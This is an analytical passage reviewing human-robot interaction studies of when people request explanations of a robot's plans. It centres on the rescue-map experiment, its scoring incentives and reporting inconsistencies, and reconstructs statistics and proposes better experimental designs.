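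A low-cost plan can also surprise someone. Suppose the robot goes through a loading bay, a route that has a cost of 3 on her map but that she had overlooked. The prediction is that she will not ask for an explanation, because the plan is optimal in her model. She may well be startled at first, but she can work out why the robot chose that route by adding up the cost. Someone who finds the map hard to read might prefer to ask.

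The studies so far do not separate unexpected actions from wasteful ones. In the dishwasher scenario, the robot's action is both unexpected and apparently wasteful, so participants who said yes to an explanation could have been responding to either. The suboptimal videos probably had the same problem, since few people expect a robot to reach for an object with slow, needless movements. A cleaner experiment would vary how efficient a plan is while keeping people's expectations the same, for example by letting them get used to an inefficient route before asking whether they want it explained.

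People may also want an explanation for reasons that have little to do with cost or surprise. Psychologists use the term "explanation-seeking curiosity" for the state that moves someone to look for an explanation. This curiosity can come from a mismatch between what a person sees and what they believed, or from what they hope to learn or do with the answer. The theory of plan explanation covers only the mismatch.

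When Han and Yanco asked people in the handover experiment why the robot should explain itself, the answers included both kinds of motive. They sorted the open-ended answers, allowing up to four reasons for each. The most common reason, mentioned by 98 of the 372 participants (26.3 per cent), was that the robot had not met their expectations. About 20 people gave this reason in each of the two versions where the robot did nothing and in the one where it looked at the cup and shook its head without moving its arm, compared with only about 10 in each of the other three. But 82 people (22 per cent) wanted to confirm that the robot would do the task, would do it correctly or could do it at all. Some wanted to fix the robot or have someone else fix it (43 people, or 11.6 per cent), and some thought they might need to correct something they had done themselves (21, or 5.6 per cent). About 53 (14.3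 per cent) wanted to understand the robot better.

Someone who wants to know whether a robot is capable, or who expects to work with it again, has a reason to ask for an explanation even when its plan looks fine. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) found a related preference with a program that played the arcade game *Frogger* and gave reasons for its moves. Participants preferred detailed reasons where the context allowed it, because these helped them form a stable mental model of the program. Such a model would be useful for later moves as well as for the one the program had just made.

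### What a free yes leaves out

To get an explanation, a person usually has to stop what she is doing, listen or read, and perhaps wait while the robot works out its answer. She has reason to ask only if the explanation is worth more to her than the time and effort it takes. Saying yes in a survey takes almost no effort, so anyone with even a slight interest can say they want an explanation.

Suppose ten people value an explanation at 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12 points. Nine would accept it for free, but only three would give up 5 points for it. A survey could accurately report that 90 per cent of these people want an explanation, but that figure would poorly predict how often they would ask for one.

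The value of an explanation depends partly on what the person has to decide. Suppose a supervisor earns 10 points for a correct verdict on a plan and nothing for a wrong one, and she is 80 per cent sure of her verdict. An explanation that removed all doubt would raise her expected earnings from 8 points to 10, so it would be worth 2 points to her, plus whatever she would give up to satisfy her curiosity. If she isn't curious and would lose 3 points by asking, she is better off not asking. The rescue-map experiment deducted points for requests, so its request rates are not comparable with answers to a survey in which asking carries no penalty.

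The surveys that offered explanations for free may understate demand in one respect. Their participants had nothing to lose if the robot's behaviour was wrong, whereas a supervisor who must answer for a bad route may care a great deal about the reason for it. Charging for explanations lowers demand, but giving people a stake in their judgement of the robot can raise it. An experiment that does both may therefore find a request rate above or below that of the free surveys.

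In the kitchen survey, Wang and colleagues had participants rate all six explanations for each scenario, whether or not they had said they wanted one. A yes was therefore an opinion about what the robot should do, and it didn't change what participants read.

Surveys also draw people's attention to behaviour they might otherwise overlook. Each scenario in the kitchen survey described the unexpected action in words, and each video in Wachowiak and colleagues' study isolated one episode and was followed by questions about how the robot should respond. Inefficiency is easy to miss when nobody points it out and the robot succeeds. When Wachowiak and colleagues gave the videos of suboptimal behaviour to the vision version of GPT-4 available in early 2024, its output mentioned the success but not the inefficiency. People are better at watching videos than that model was, but in Sukkerd and colleagues'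 experiment, people without contrastive explanations still recognised only 44 per cent of the routes that were not the best.

If people want an explanation only for the inefficiencies they notice, the two chances multiply:

$$P(\text{want}) = P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{want} \mid \text{notice})$$

A survey that points out the odd behaviour measures only how often people want an explanation once they have noticed it. The kitchen survey implies a figure of 89 per cent for a middling level of surprise. Multiplying that by 44 per cent for noticing gives about 39 per cent. These numbers come from different tasks and different people, so the result is only an illustration. But it shows how nearly everyone could want inefficient behaviour explained when they notice it, and still say nothing about most of the inefficient plans a robot shows them.

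## The rescue-map experiment: design and results

In the rescue-map experiment, Chakraborti and colleagues had 27 people each play the commander of a search-and-rescue robot and judge its plans on 12 maps. Participants could earn money by judging plans correctly but lost points when they asked for an explanation. The researchers reported the results in 2019 at HRI, a conference on human-robot interaction. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati gave a second account the same year in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, a paper for the AI conference IJCAI. The two reports describe the same design but differ on how often people failed to ask about plans that looked poor.

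### The task

In the scenario, the robot is inside a building damaged by a disaster, and its commander is outside with a map drawn before the damage. Rubble has since blocked some passages, and collapsed walls may have opened others. The robot can clear some of the rubble, but not all, and clearing it takes extra effort. The two models differ only in their maps, so every correction in an explanation is about the building rather than what the robot can do.

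Participants worked with a mock version of the commander's screen, without a real robot. Each map went as follows.

1. The screen showed a map, a starting point and a goal. Participants knew that the robot's map might be different.
2. The participant asked for a plan, and the robot's route appeared as a highlighted series of paths between waypoints.
3. She could call the plan optimal, call it satisficing, ask for an explanation, or pass.
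4. If she asked, the explanation appeared as a set of changes to her map. She then gave her verdict or passed, and moved on to the next map.

Participants earned 50 points for a correct verdict and lost 20 for a wrong one. They lost 5 points each time they requested an explanation, regardless of what happened next, and lost none for passing.

| What the participant did | Points without asking | Points after asking |
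| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the right verdict | +50 | +45 |
| Gave the wrong verdict | −20 | −25 |
| Passed | 0 | −5 |
| Accepted a plan the robot could not carry out | −400 (threatened) | −405 (threatened) |

The last row never applied, because every plan in the experiment could be carried out. The researchers still told participants that they would lose 400 points for calling a plan feasible or optimal if it could not be carried out, to stop them from guessing about plans they did not understand. "Optimal" and "satisficing" both imply that a plan works, so a participant who believed the threat could avoid the risk completely only by passing.

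Everyone received \$10 for taking part. The bonus was \$10 for a score of at least 540, \$7 for a score between 440 and 540, \$5 between 340 and 440, and \$3 between 240 and 340. Lower scores earned no bonus. The highest possible score was 600. Someone who asked about all 12 plans and judged every one correctly would have scored 540, just enough for the top bonus.

The researchers charged people a small amount for asking so that they would ask only when unsure. They set a larger reward and penalty for the verdict so that people would judge carefully. They also wanted to imitate the high stakes of a real rescue.

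The researchers define a correct decision for people who had asked for an explanation, but neither report includes the rule for people who judged without one. For the robot's best plan, the game presumably counted "optimal" as right. For an explicable plan, the two maps lead to opposite verdicts, and the researchers do not say which verdict earned the 50 points.

### The plans and what a request returned

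On six of the 12 maps, participants always saw the robot's best plan. On the other six, they saw either that plan or a substitute, which was an explicable or balanced plan. According to the HRI report, three of these six maps had both kinds of substitute and the other three had only one.

Chakraborti and colleagues demonstrate a balanced plan with a robot that has to photograph a spot in a damaged building. The commander expects it to use a passage that rubble has closed. The robot's best route goes through an opening made by the collapse. To show that this route is the best, the robot has to make three corrections: the expected passage is closed, and two other stretches are open. The robot could instead clear some rubble and take a less efficient route. It would then only have to explain that the expected passage is closed, because the commander already believes that the rest of that route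 is open.

The plans in the experiment involved the same trade-off between cost and the length of the explanation.

| Plan | On the person's map | Average cost to the robot | What a request returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot's best plan | Suboptimal | 5.5 | A model patch, plan patch or minimally complete explanation, chosen at random |
| Balanced plan | Suboptimal | 8.5 | A shorter explanation, with one correction on average |
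| Explicable plan | Optimal | 16 | An empty explanation |

Minimally complete explanations of the robot's best plan contained 2.5 corrections on average. Explicable plans needed none, but had almost three times the cost of the robot's best plan.

A participant who asked about an explicable plan lost 5 points and saw no change to her map. Her map could still be wrong, because the robot's map could contain a much better route.

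The maps came from a companion study in which people played the robot. Each participant saw the true map, a plan and a teammate's faulty map, and had to annotate the faulty map to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal. The researchers analysed the work of 22 people. The 12 who could write as much as they liked mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other 10, who had to use as little information as possible, mostly produced minimally complete explanations. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that people were willing to list everything because the maps differed in only a few places and there was no time limit.

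Most people in the companion study agreed that map corrections were necessary to explain a plan, but they were less sure that corrections were enough. Some added notes comparing the plan's cost with that of other routes. In the main experiment, the robot's explanations contained only corrections, so participants had to make any such comparison themselves.

### Verdicts after an explanation

Most participants who asked for an explanation ("overwhelmingly" so, according to Chakraborti and colleagues) then judged the plan correctly. The researchers chart the shares of correct judgments, incorrect judgments and passes for each map.

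This result is less impressive because the correct answer after a model patch or minimally complete explanation was always "optimal". Both kinds of explanation always make the robot's plan optimal on the corrected map. A participant who assumed that any explanation meant the plan was fine, and called it optimal without checking, would have been right every time.

Plan patch explanations are a better test because, on some maps, they could not show that the plan was the best one, even though it was optimal on the robot's map. The correct decision in these cases was to recognise only that the plan would work. The researchers report that participants made the right choice here too, and conclude that people can tell complete explanations from incomplete ones.

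That conclusion rests on few judgements. The researchers say in their description of the design that plan patch explanations could not prove optimality on four of the 12 maps, but they list five in the results. Five maps and 27 people give 135 responses. If a plan patch explanation was available for a third of these and people asked for it 60 per cent of the time, about 27 judgements would remain, and fewer if some of those maps also used substitute plans. The published accuracy figures could also be slightly off, depending on which count of maps the researchers used to mark the answers.

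The chart covers only people who chose to ask for an explanation, and the study had no control group like the one in Sukkerd and colleagues' experiment. The chart therefore can't show how much the explanations improved people's judgments.

In a questionnaire at the end, most participants agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand. A majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased during the study.

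### How often people asked

Participants sometimes asked for an explanation when they were predicted not to, and sometimes didn't ask when they were predicted to. Still, they asked much more often about plans that looked suboptimal than about explicable ones. The two reports give these figures.

| | HRI report | IJCAI report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses behind the rates | No number given | 54, from two maps |
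| Asked about explicable plans | About a third | Almost a third |
| Did not ask about plans that looked suboptimal | Around 40% | 20–25% |
| Implied request rate for those plans | Around 60% | 75–80% |
| Balanced plans | No separate results | Similar to the robot's best plan |
| Total responses in the experiment | No number given | 382 |

The reports agree on over-asking (requests to explain explicable plans) but differ on under-asking (no request when a plan looked suboptimal). The request rate was higher for plans that looked suboptimal than for explicable plans by about 27 percentage points in the HRI report and about 45 in the IJCAI report. The theory therefore separates plans that people ask about from plans they accept considerably better in the IJCAI report.

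The standards for success also differ between the two reports. In the HRI report, the researchers hypothesized that participants would not ask about explicable plans, and they marked this hypothesis with a tick and a question mark in the summary. The hypothesis in the IJCAI report is only that people would ask about explicable plans less often than about the others, which the results satisfy. That report also includes the other half of the prediction as a hypothesis.

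These hypotheses may not have been fixed in advance. Chakraborti and colleagues' February 2018 preprint of the HRI paper already contains the same finding about explicable plans, but it has no list of hypotheses for this experiment and no figure for how often people failed to ask.

Both under-asking figures could still be correct. The IJCAI figure comes from only the two maps that, according to that report, had both a balanced plan and a fully explicable one, while the HRI figure may cover all 12 maps. If so, participants would have asked more often on those two maps than on the rest. The HRI report counts three maps with both kinds of plan, and neither report explains the difference.

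A rough calculation shows that this is possible. With 27 people and 12 maps, there should have been 324 responses. Chakraborti and colleagues count 25 responses to balanced plans and 40 to explicable ones, which leaves 259 to the robot's best plan. If people did not ask for an explanation in 40 per cent of those cases, that is about 104 responses. The two maps account for 29 of the 259 responses and, at the IJCAI rate, for about 6 of the 104 in which people did not ask. On the remaining maps, people would then not have asked in 98 of 230 cases, or 43 per cent. A sample of only two maps could be unusual, but the reports do not confirm that this explains the difference.

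### A count that does not add up

The calculation assumes 324 responses, the number that 27 people would give by judging 12 maps once each. The IJCAI report gives a total of 382, which is 58 more than this design allows. The count of 54 for the two maps does fit the design, because 27 people judging two maps once each would give 54 responses.

In the 2018 preprint of the HRI paper, Chakraborti and colleagues instead describe 382 as the number of cases "that required explanations" and report the 25 balanced and 40 explicable plans alongside it. If these are separate groups, they total 447, which is even further from 324.

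Another number in the papers gives some support to the preprint's description. The researchers based their figures for minimally complete explanations on 124 cases. If the game chose each of the three kinds of explanation equally often, about a third of the responses to the robot's best plan should have involved this kind. A third of 382 is 127, close to 124, whereas a third of 259 is 86. So 382 may be the number of responses to the robot's best plan alone, but then the total number of responses would be far more than the stated number of participants could have given.

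The extra responses might have come from people the researchers later left out of the participant count, or from participants who judged some maps more than once. Neither report mentions such cases. The figures based on the 54 responses are the safest because that number fits the design, but they also use the least data.

### How uncertain the rates are

Of the 54 responses, 13 were to explicable plans and 12 to balanced ones, which leaves 29 to the robot's best plan. The IJCAI report gives rates for these groups but not the number of requests in each, so the counts below are reconstructed from the rates. "Almost a third" of 13 is most likely 4. A silence rate of 20 to 25 per cent fits 3 of the 12 responses to balanced plans and 6 of the 29 to the robot's best plan, although 7 of 29 would fit too.

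To see how precise such a rate is, one can calculate a Wilson interval, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for a proportion that works reasonably well in small samples. With $\hat p$ for the observed proportion, $n$ for the number of responses and $z = 1.96$, it is:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Plan | Requests (reconstructed) | Request rate | 95% interval |
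| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicable | 4 of 13 | 31% | 13% to 58% |
| Balanced | 9 of 12 | 75% | 47% to 91% |
| Robot's best plan | 23 of 29 | 79% | 62% to 90% |

The rate of over-asking could be as low as one in eight or higher than one in two. If "about a third" in the HRI report refers to all 40 responses to explicable plans, it probably means around 13 requests, and the interval narrows to 20–48 per cent. Even 20 per cent is well above the zero that the theory predicts.

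The reports include no significance tests for these rates. In an earlier version of the IJCAI paper, Chakraborti and colleagues wrote that explicable plans drew "significantly less" requests, but they reported no test there either. In the reconstructed numbers, explicable plans drew 4 requests in 13 responses, and the other two kinds drew 32 in 41. Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables of counts, gives a p-value of about 0.005, so a difference this large would be unlikely if people asked equally often about both. The test treats all 54 responses as independent, but each participant gave two of them, so the true p-value may differ somewhat.

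The evidence that people respond the same way to balanced plans and to the robot's best plan is much weaker. Both look suboptimal on the person's map, so the theory predicts no difference, and the rates of 75 and 79 per cent are close. But with only 12 responses to balanced plans, the experiment might easily have failed to detect a true rate 25 points lower than the rate for the robot's best plan.

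### Differences between participants

Chakraborti and colleagues plotted how often each participant asked about plans that looked suboptimal. The distribution seemed to be bimodal, with some people asking about most of these plans and others about few. The researchers had expected something closer to a normal distribution, with most people near the average. They judged the shape by eye, and a chart of 27 people can show two peaks by chance, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

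If the split between the two groups is real, the average request rate describes hardly anyone. Suppose half of the participants ask about 90 per cent of the plans that look suboptimal, and the other half ask about 30 per cent. The average would be 60 per cent, as in the HRI report, but nobody would ask at that rate. Knowing which group a person belongs to, as well as how the plan looks on her map, would help predict whether she will ask.

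Such differences also make the average less precise, because we learn less about people in general from ten answers by one person than from one answer by each of ten people. If each of the 27 participants in this invented example judged ten such plans, the average would have a margin of error of about 12 points, compared with 6 for 270 independent answers. The HRI report's figure of 40 per cent for under-asking could therefore be off by more than 10 points, even if it comes from all 12 maps.

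The rate for explicable plans may depend even more on who saw them. If it is based on only 13 responses, they came from at most 13 people, and having two or three more or fewer frequent askers among them could change the rate by 15 or 20 points. The researchers did not report whether the people who asked about explicable plans also asked about most of the other plans.

The participants were probably similar to one another in other ways. They were between 19 and 31 years old, and 22 were men, 4 were women, and one gave no details. The researchers recruited participants for the companion study by emailing the student body. They do not describe recruitment for the main experiment, but the ages suggest that these participants were students too. A working rescue commander would have experience of damaged buildings and out-of-date maps, and might ask for explanations more or less often than these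 participants did.

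## Why people asked about plans that looked good

People asked for an explanation of explicable plans about a third of the time, even though these plans were optimal on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues describe the requests as an artifact of "risk-averse behavior" that the game encouraged. They also see them as a sign of mental effort, since people are not perfect planners and may struggle to check a route.

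These reasons depend on each other. People have little reason to be cautious if they can easily see that a route is the best, or if a wrong answer has no consequences for them. But the two reasons lead to different predictions outside the game. If people asked because of the scoring, requests should be rarer where mistakes matter less. If they asked because they couldn't check the plans, we should expect requests wherever routes are complicated.

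The experiment used only one scoring scheme, so it can't show how the request rate would have changed under another. However, we can calculate from the published rules when asking was a good bet. Chakraborti and colleagues did not report this calculation, so all the payoff figures below are new, and they depend on assumptions about what participants believed.

### When asking earned points

Suppose a participant wants the highest average score and is sure for now that the plan can be carried out. Let $p$ be her confidence in the verdict she would give without asking. She wins 50 points if she is right and loses 20 if she is wrong, so answering at once is worth

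$$50p - 20(1-p) = 70p - 20.$$

If she asks, she pays 5 points and then answers with a chance $a$ of being right. Asking is worth $70a - 25$, which is more than she would get by answering at once when

$$a - p > \frac{5}{70} \approx 0.071.$$

Asking for an explanation therefore raises her expected score if she expects it to improve her accuracy by more than about 7 percentage points. If she expects the explanation to show her the right answer for certain, $a$ is 1 and asking guarantees her 45 points. Asking is then the better choice whenever her confidence is below about 93 per cent.

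| Confidence before asking | Answer at once | Ask, if the explanation settles the matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 15 | 45 |
| 70% | 29 | 45 |
| 80% | 36 | 45 |
| 90% | 43 | 45 |
| 95% | 46.5 | 45 |
| 100% | 50 | 45 |

Below 93 per cent, asking gives a participant both a higher average score and less risk, so even someone indifferent to risk should ask. Risk aversion, which economists define as accepting a lower average return to avoid uncertainty, would matter only above 93 per cent. At 95 per cent, for instance, a participant who asks gives up 1.5 points on average in exchange for a certain 45.

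An explanation can be worth spending points on even if it leaves a participant unsure. If she would be right 70 per cent of the time without an explanation and 90 per cent of the time with one, she would earn an average of 29 points by answering at once and 38 by asking first.

The rescue maps were probably not hard to read. Chakraborti and colleagues chose search and rescue partly because untrained people can follow it more easily than, say, a logistics problem. But the shortest route on the screen was not always optimal, because clearing rubble also counted against a route. Participants had to compare detours with clearing rubble before they could be sure that a route was optimal.

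### The threat of losing 400 points

The figures so far do not account for the warning that participants would lose 400 points if they accepted a plan the robot could not carry out. No such plan appeared in the game, but participants did not know that.

Take a participant who is certain that the plan is optimal provided the robot can carry it out, and let $q$ be the chance she gives to its being impossible. Assume that an explanation would reveal the problem and that she would then pass. The two choices are worth

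$$\text{answer at once: } 50(1-q) - 400q = 50 - 450q$$

$$\text{ask: } 45(1-q) - 5q = 45 - 50q.$$

Asking is better when $400q > 5$, that is, when $q$ is above 1.25 per cent. If she is also only 95 per cent sure that a workable plan is optimal, the threshold falls to about 0.4 per cent.

The threat discouraged guesses, but it also gave people who fully understood a plan a reason to ask about it. A participant looking at an old map of a damaged building could easily think that the chance of hidden rubble on the route was greater than one in 80. Seeing 11 workable plans in a row could not have reassured her much, because there would be an 87 per cent chance of that even if one plan in 80 were impossible.

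On these assumptions, it is surprising that people asked about explicable plans only a third of the time. They may not have taken the threat seriously, may not have expected an explanation to reveal a blocked route, or may have ignored a small risk without weighing it. Neither report includes data on what participants thought the chance was.

This worry should disappear once the robot has completed its route. In discussing their companion study, Chakraborti and colleagues point out that someone who sees a robot get through a passage she thought was blocked can correct her own map. Likewise, after the robot has arrived, the commander no longer needs to ask whether it can get there, although she may still wonder whether it could have done so more efficiently.

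### What a request cost in money

Participants lost 5 points for every request, but they did not necessarily lose any money. A participant who asked on all 12 maps and judged every plan correctly scored $12 \times 45 = 540$, the threshold for the top bonus, and received the same \$10 as someone who scored 600 without asking.

The next table compares never asking with always asking, assuming the participant gives a verdict on every map and the 400-point penalty never applies.

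| Wrong verdicts | Never asked: score and bonus | Always asked: score and bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 600, \$10 | 540, \$10 |
| 1 | 530, \$7 | 470, \$7 |
| 2 | 460, \$7 | 400, \$5 |
| 3 | 390, \$5 | 330, \$3 |
| 4 | 320, \$3 | 260, \$3 |
| 5 | 250, \$3 | 190, none |

A participant could make 12 requests and still earn the top bonus, but a single wrong verdict ruled it out. The 93 per cent threshold applies to someone trying to maximise their points, not their bonus. Suppose a participant has a 95 per cent chance of being right on each map without help and would always be right after an explanation. She would average 558 points if she never asked, 18 more than if she always asked. But her average bonus would be about \$8.60, compared with a certain \$10 if she always asked. If she knew the bonus bands and cared only about the money, she should ask every time.

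The bonus bands therefore weakened the incentive the researchers had built into the points, because a participant who expected to get everything right could ask for an explanation without losing money. A flat rate per point would have made every request cost money.

Most participants probably did not expect a perfect score, so a request could cost them money. The bands were 100 points apart and worth \$2 or \$3 each, so 5 points were worth about 10 to 15 cents on average. Someone tired of tracing alternative routes could get the robot's help for that price, and the request would then reflect the effort of checking more than any fear of being wrong.

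### Two meanings of a good plan

These explicable plans were good when judged by the participant's map. For the robot, their average cost was 16, compared with 5.5 for its own best plans. The two averages come from different sets of responses, so the gap on any one map could be larger or smaller, but the explicable plans clearly had a high cost for the robot.

Participants knew that the maps might differ, so even someone who had checked the route perfectly might ask for an explanation because she doubted the map. If a collapsed wall had opened a short cut, the route that looked best to her could be a detour.

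Chakraborti and colleagues do not say which map determined the right answer, so it is unclear how much this doubt should have mattered. The scores for an explicable plan would have been as follows:

| What the participant did | If her map decided | If the robot's map decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Said "optimal" at once | +50 | −20 |
| Said "satisficing" at once | −20 | +50 |
| Asked, then said "optimal" | +45 | −25 |
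| Asked, then said "satisficing" | −25 | +45 |
| Asked, then passed | −5 | −5 |

Suppose a participant is 95 per cent sure that the route is the best on her map, and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that no difference between the maps changes the answer. If her own map determines the right answer, her confidence in "optimal" is 95 per cent and she can expect to score slightly more by answering at once. If the robot's map determines it, her confidence falls to about 76 per cent ($0.95 \times 0.80$). Answering at once is then worth 33 points, while asking is worth 45 if she expects the explanation to settle the question, so she should ask.

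The empty explanation did not resolve this doubt, and a participant could wrongly take it to mean that her map was accurate. If the score depended on her map, the empty explanation was useful confirmation for someone who had found the route hard to check, but if it depended on the robot's map, the explanation could lead her to the wrong verdict. In that case, asking every time would not have guaranteed the top bonus, because one wrong verdict on an explicable plan would have lowered a score of 540 to 470.

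Participants had little chance to learn that asking about an explicable plan returned an empty explanation. The 27 participants saw 40 such plans in total, an average of about 1.5 each, so someone who asked about one might never have seen another.

### Whether the requests were irrational

The requests contradict the theory's prediction, but the participants who asked may still have been rational. A participant could have had good reason to ask if she couldn't rule out a better route, distrusted her map or feared the 400-point penalty. Because asking had so little downside, even a modest doubt was enough to justify it.

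Some of these requests turned out to be useless. If a participant already meant to call the plan optimal and the explanation was empty, she lost 5 points and had no reason to change her mind. But she had to decide whether to ask before she saw the explanation, which might have revealed a blocked passage or a shortcut.

The requests do not show that people were calculating carefully, either. The experiment did not record how confident participants were before they asked, so we cannot tell how many were below the 93 per cent threshold. Some may have been curious, and others may have asked about most plans out of habit. The low price also makes the request rate a poor guide to how many people would interrupt their work to question a real robot about a sensible-looking route.

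Of the two reasons that Chakraborti and colleagues give, the scoring explains well why a small doubt could lead to a request, but not where the doubt came from. It also can't explain why people asked much less often about explicable plans than about plans that looked suboptimal, since the points were the same for both. How the plan looked on the map must have affected their confidence or their curiosity. Two likely sources of the remaining doubt are the difficulty of checking the route and the warning about the maps.

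### Scoring that could separate the causes

A new experiment would have to tell participants which map determines the right answer. If they knew that only the map on the screen counted, hidden shortcuts would no longer matter to their score. The researchers could then drop the 400-point threat and tell participants that every plan works. If participants still asked for explanations, the reason would have to be difficulty with the route, a wish for certainty or curiosity.

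To test whether participants asked for explanations because the plans were hard to check, the researchers could show half of them the lowest possible cost of a route on their map, next to the cost of the robot's plan. If the two numbers match, the plan is optimal and participants don't need to check it themselves. Far fewer requests from this half would mean that the difficulty of checking had prompted the others to ask. If both halves asked at about the same rate, that difficulty would not explain the requests well.

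Caution needs a different test, in which the routes stay the same and the stakes change. With a reward $R$ for a right answer, a penalty $L$ for a wrong one and a price $c$ for asking, a fully informative explanation is worth buying when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{R+L}.$$

Removing the 20-point penalty would lower the threshold only from 93 to 90 per cent, so this change would be a weak test. Deducting 20 points for asking, instead of 5, would lower the threshold to 71 per cent. If asking took 35 points or more, someone choosing between two verdicts would always score at least as well on average by picking the likelier one. People who still asked would be doing so for certainty or out of curiosity.

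Participants should also state their confidence as a percentage before they can ask for an explanation. Sukkerd and colleagues recorded both confidence and correctness in their route experiment, but they did not charge for explanations. With both measures and a price, researchers could distinguish a participant who asks when 70 per cent sure, which is the better choice given the payoffs, from one who asks even when 99 per cent sure. They could also identify people who judge routes accurately but do not trust their own judgement. Every participant, including those who go on to ask, would need to give a provisional verdict before seeing any explanation, so that researchers could measure their accuracy before an explanation corrects it.

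## Why people did not ask about plans that looked bad

Participants in the rescue-map experiment also did not ask about many plans that looked suboptimal on their own map, around 40 per cent in the HRI report and 20 to 25 per cent in the IJCAI report. This is harder to understand than the extra requests about explicable plans, because the scoring penalized asking so lightly. Participants who stayed silent either had little doubt about the plan or did not weigh the risk of silence against the penalty for asking.

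In the corridor example, the robot proposes B, which has a cost of 7 on the supervisor's map, although A has a cost of only 4. She might have had little doubt for at least four reasons, and they lead to different answers.

| Why she does not ask | What she thinks | Her answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She missed the cheaper route | Nothing is better than B | Optimal |
| She trusts the robot's newer map | Something must be wrong with A | Optimal |
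| She is sure the plan is poor | The robot is wasting 3 units | Satisficing |
| She worked out how the building has changed | Rubble has blocked A | Optimal, with confidence |

A participant could also pass without asking. That would suggest she was unsure and did not expect an explanation to help, which fits none of the four.

### Missing the cheaper route

A supervisor who never thinks of route A believes she has checked the plan and found nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues found that people want explanations of things that surprise them, and a route she hasn't thought of can't surprise her.

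In both reports, Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the lack of questions about plans that looked bad mostly to people's limited ability to draw inferences. In the HRI report, they add that the theory's current formulation is also limited.

A rough calculation shows whether missed routes could account for all of the silence. Suppose participants always asked when they noticed a cheaper route. When they didn't notice one, they treated the plan like any other good-looking plan and asked a third of the time. If they noticed a cheaper route in a share $n$ of cases, then

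$$\text{request rate} = n + 0.33\,(1 - n).$$

A request rate of 60 per cent implies that people noticed a better route about 40 per cent of the time, and a rate of 77.5 per cent, the middle of the IJCAI range, implies about 66 per cent. In Sukkerd and colleagues' experiment, people without contrastive explanations recognised 44 per cent of the routes that were not the best. The tasks were different, but people seem to miss better routes often enough to explain how often they did not ask.

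Missed routes do not explain one kind of plan well, though. In the researchers' demonstration, the robot's best route runs through an opening that is missing from the commander's map. If some of the plans in the experiment were like this, their routes would have looked impossible to participants. A participant who called such a plan optimal probably concluded that the map was wrong.

### Trusting the robot's map

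A supervisor may see that A is better than B on her map and still call B optimal, because only the robot is inside the building. Zahedi and Sreedharan (2021) describe this attitude in *Trust-Aware Planning*, where they expect a supervisor who trusts a robot to be less likely to stop it when it does something unexpected, since she may believe its model is more accurate.

Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, express the idea as a formula. The person considers several models $M$ that the robot might be using and gives each a probability. Her trust rises with the overall chance that the robot will meet some standard:

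$$P(\text{meets the standard}) = \sum_M P(\text{meets the standard} \mid M)\,P(M)$$

Suppose a supervisor judges the robot by whether it takes the best route the building allows. After seeing plan B, she is 80 per cent sure that the robot has a newer map than hers, and she thinks a robot with a newer map finds the best route 95 per cent of the time. If the robot has the same map as hers, B is certainly not the best route. The chance that B is the best route is then $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0$, or 76 per cent.

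She would answer "optimal" if she had to choose, but her confidence is well below the 93 per cent at which not asking became the better choice. Trust therefore explains the silence of people who trusted the robot almost completely, or who did not think their remaining doubt was worth asking about.

People can also show trust by only spot-checking a robot's plans. *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior* (2019) treats a supervisor's choice not to observe a robot's plan as a form of trust, and reports that people often split their time between monitoring and other tasks. A participant who asked about only every second plan would skip many that looked bad, so we could not tell from her silence how a plan looked to her.

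Chakraborti and colleagues considered whether participants did not ask because they trusted the robot. They found no clear trend, such as requests becoming rarer as trust increased. This is only weak evidence against the trust explanation, because participants knew from the start that the maps might differ. They could have deferred to the robot from the first map onwards and stayed silent throughout, which would leave no trend.

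The researchers also asked about trust only in the questionnaire at the end, so they could not check whether participants asked for fewer explanations after their trust had risen. They do not report a statistical test for the trend in requests. If people saw about 260 of the robot's best plans in total, a fall in the request rate from 65 per cent in the first half of the game to 55 per cent in the second would be only about 1.6 standard errors, which is easy to miss. Practice might also have made people better at spotting detours, and so hidden a fall in requests due to trust.

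Zahedi and Sreedharan measured trust more closely, in an experiment about watching a robot rather than questioning it. Over ten rounds, 79 people, nearly all students, supervised a robot using a map that differed from the robot's. In each round, they could either watch the robot and stop it if necessary, or leave it alone and earn 100 extra points by labelling images. They lost 200 points if the robot failed. After every round, they answered four questions about their trust.

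| Trust level | Estimated chance of watching the robot |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest | 72% |
| Second lowest | 64% |
| Second highest | 52% |
| Highest | 23% |

People who trusted the robot more checked on it much less. This makes the trust explanation more plausible for the rescue maps. However, the researchers did not assign trust levels at random, and people gave up 100 points when they chose to watch. The robot's task also changed with the participant's trust, which could have affected whether they chose to watch.

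Another result from the same experiment suggests why the rescue-map data might show no trend. One group always saw the robot's own best plans, which looked wrong on their maps, and received no explanations. This group's trust in the robot did not rise significantly between the first round and the last. Rescue-map participants who rarely asked for explanations similarly saw many odd-looking plans and few reasons for them, so their trust may also have stayed at its starting level.

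### Being sure that the plan is poor

Participants had to decide whether each plan was optimal, and an obvious detour seems to be enough to conclude that a plan is not. A supervisor who is certain that B wastes 3 units can immediately answer "satisficing" and expect 50 points. She may not know why the robot chose B, but the game does not reward her for finding out.

The game presumably used the robot's map to judge whether a plan was the robot's best. If so, her answer was wrong and lost her 20 points, because it was correct only for her own map, which did not match the building.

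People may be much less likely to stay silent about a plan that looks bad outside the game. The participants only had to label the plan, whereas a rescue commander has to decide whether to let the robot go ahead. If she finds the plan wasteful, she has a reason to stop it or question it.

The size of the detour could help show whether people stayed silent because they were sure the plan was poor or because they missed a shorter route. Large detours are easier to notice, so silence should become rarer as detours get longer if people missed the shorter route, and more common if they were sure the plan was poor. Chakraborti and colleagues could test this with their existing data by comparing the length of each plan with that of the shortest possible route, both measured on the participant's map.

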